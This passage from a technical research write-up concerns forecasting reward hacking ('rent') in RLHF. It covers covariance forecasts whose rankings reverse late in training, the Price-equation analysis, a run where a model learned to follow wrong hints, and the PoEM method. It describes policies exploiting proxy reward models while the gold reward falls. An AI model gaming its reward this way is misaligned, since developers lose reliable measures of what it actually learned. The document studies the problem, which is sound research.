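The forecast ranked the edits correctly for steps 20 to 30, except that it swapped the top two (Spearman correlation 0.94). By steps 160 to 200, the correlation had fallen to −0.77, and the edit that looked best in the forecast and early in training had produced the most rent. A short trial run would have misled the developer in the same way.

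Rent fell under all three upgrades, most with the 80,000-pair Qwen model and least with the Llama model, and this order was the same early and at step 200. But three reward models can be ranked in only six ways, so the match could be chance. Simpler measures might also have given the same order. For example, Qwen models trained on 20,000 pairs were 86.6% accurate on held-out pairs, and the corresponding Llama models were 79.7% accurate.

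The forecast also ranked 13 reward-rule changes from the earlier project with a correlation of 0.97 at step 100. This is weaker evidence than the planted edits because the researchers already knew the outcomes, and several of the changes were audits that directly penalized the policy for rent. For gold reward, the correlation was only 0.40.

As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold models stand in for people and also labeled the proxies' training data. Independent language-model judges agreed with the gold reward on about 85% of pairs.

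### Why a local forecast expires

The covariance describes the policy's initial responses, and training changes them. A feature found in half of all responses has a variance of 0.25. Once it appears in 95% of them, the variance is below 0.05, and the same reward for the feature changes its frequency about a fifth as much. Training can also produce responses that were rare in the initial sample, with errors that the initial covariance could not reflect.

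Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, separate these later changes from the covariance formula itself. They use the Price equation from evolutionary biology. For any property $s$ that belongs to a response, one update changes its average by exactly

$$\Delta \mathbb{E}[s] = \text{Cov}_t(\omega_t, s), \qquad \omega_t = \frac{\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}.$$

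The ratio $\omega_t$ comes from the actual update, so the equation needs no assumption about the optimizer. But $\omega_t$ is unknown until the update has happened, so the equation can account for a change but not forecast it. In a 2-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics problems, estimates recomputed at every update had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured changes in internal features.

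Another of their experiments suggests a limit on any forecast made at the start of training. They rewarded a small model only for correct arithmetic, but included a user's hint in each question. When the hints were right 75% of the time, two of three runs ended with a model that followed almost every wrong hint, and the third did not. The runs differed only in their random seeds.

In the planted edits, nearly all the late rise in rent came from a falling gold reward. The proxy reward, measured with the original proxy, moved by at most 0.02 standard deviations. Differences in reward scale did not cause the ranking to reverse, because it still reversed when Wang and colleagues equalized the initial reward spread, and again under GRPO. The rise in rent was largest where the policy had moved furthest from its starting point in KL divergence, especially after cuts in the price of headers. Wang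 and colleagues tested whether this distance was the cause, using the equal price rise and cut. The policy did move further after the cut, but the gold reward did not fall in step with the distance. The cause of the reversal is still unknown.

Wang and colleagues then recomputed the covariance on policies from step 400 of that experiment. With $\beta = 0.02$, after training with the reward model built to encourage formatting, the incentive to add formatting had fallen to 0.68 times its initial value, about the same as on the placebo policy. After training with the reward model built to discourage formatting, the incentive to remove it had doubled. With $\beta = 0.005$, this second incentive had changed sign for all three starting policies, so the reward model built to discourage formatting now rewarded it, relative to the placebo. These policies wrote answers 110 to 170 tokens longer than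 the placebo policies, but Wang and colleagues do not know why the sign changed.

A developer can therefore use a checkpoint to find out that the original forecast no longer applies. The researchers recomputed the covariance only at the end of the runs, so they did not test whether the new covariance would correctly forecast the next stretch of training.

*PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) avoids the small-step approximation by reusing already trained policies. It relies on the link between scores and log-ratios, $\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, that direct preference optimization also uses. If a new reward is a weighted sum of old ones, its optimal policy combines the old policies' log-ratios with the same weights. The method estimates these weights by regression on a small set of scored responses, after centering the scores within each prompt. For combinations of reward models,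 the predicted policies achieved 78% to 108% of the reward gain of policies trained on the combination.

For a new reward outside the old set, Hamidieh and colleagues first measure how much of the new reward's variation the old policies' log-ratios explain. Of the 23 predictions that passed this check, three recovered less than half of the reward gain and were no closer to the trained policy than the starting model was. Of the 27 that did not pass, 15 failed in both ways. The method requires several already trained policies, and they have not tested whether it predicts unintended effects such as rare failures.
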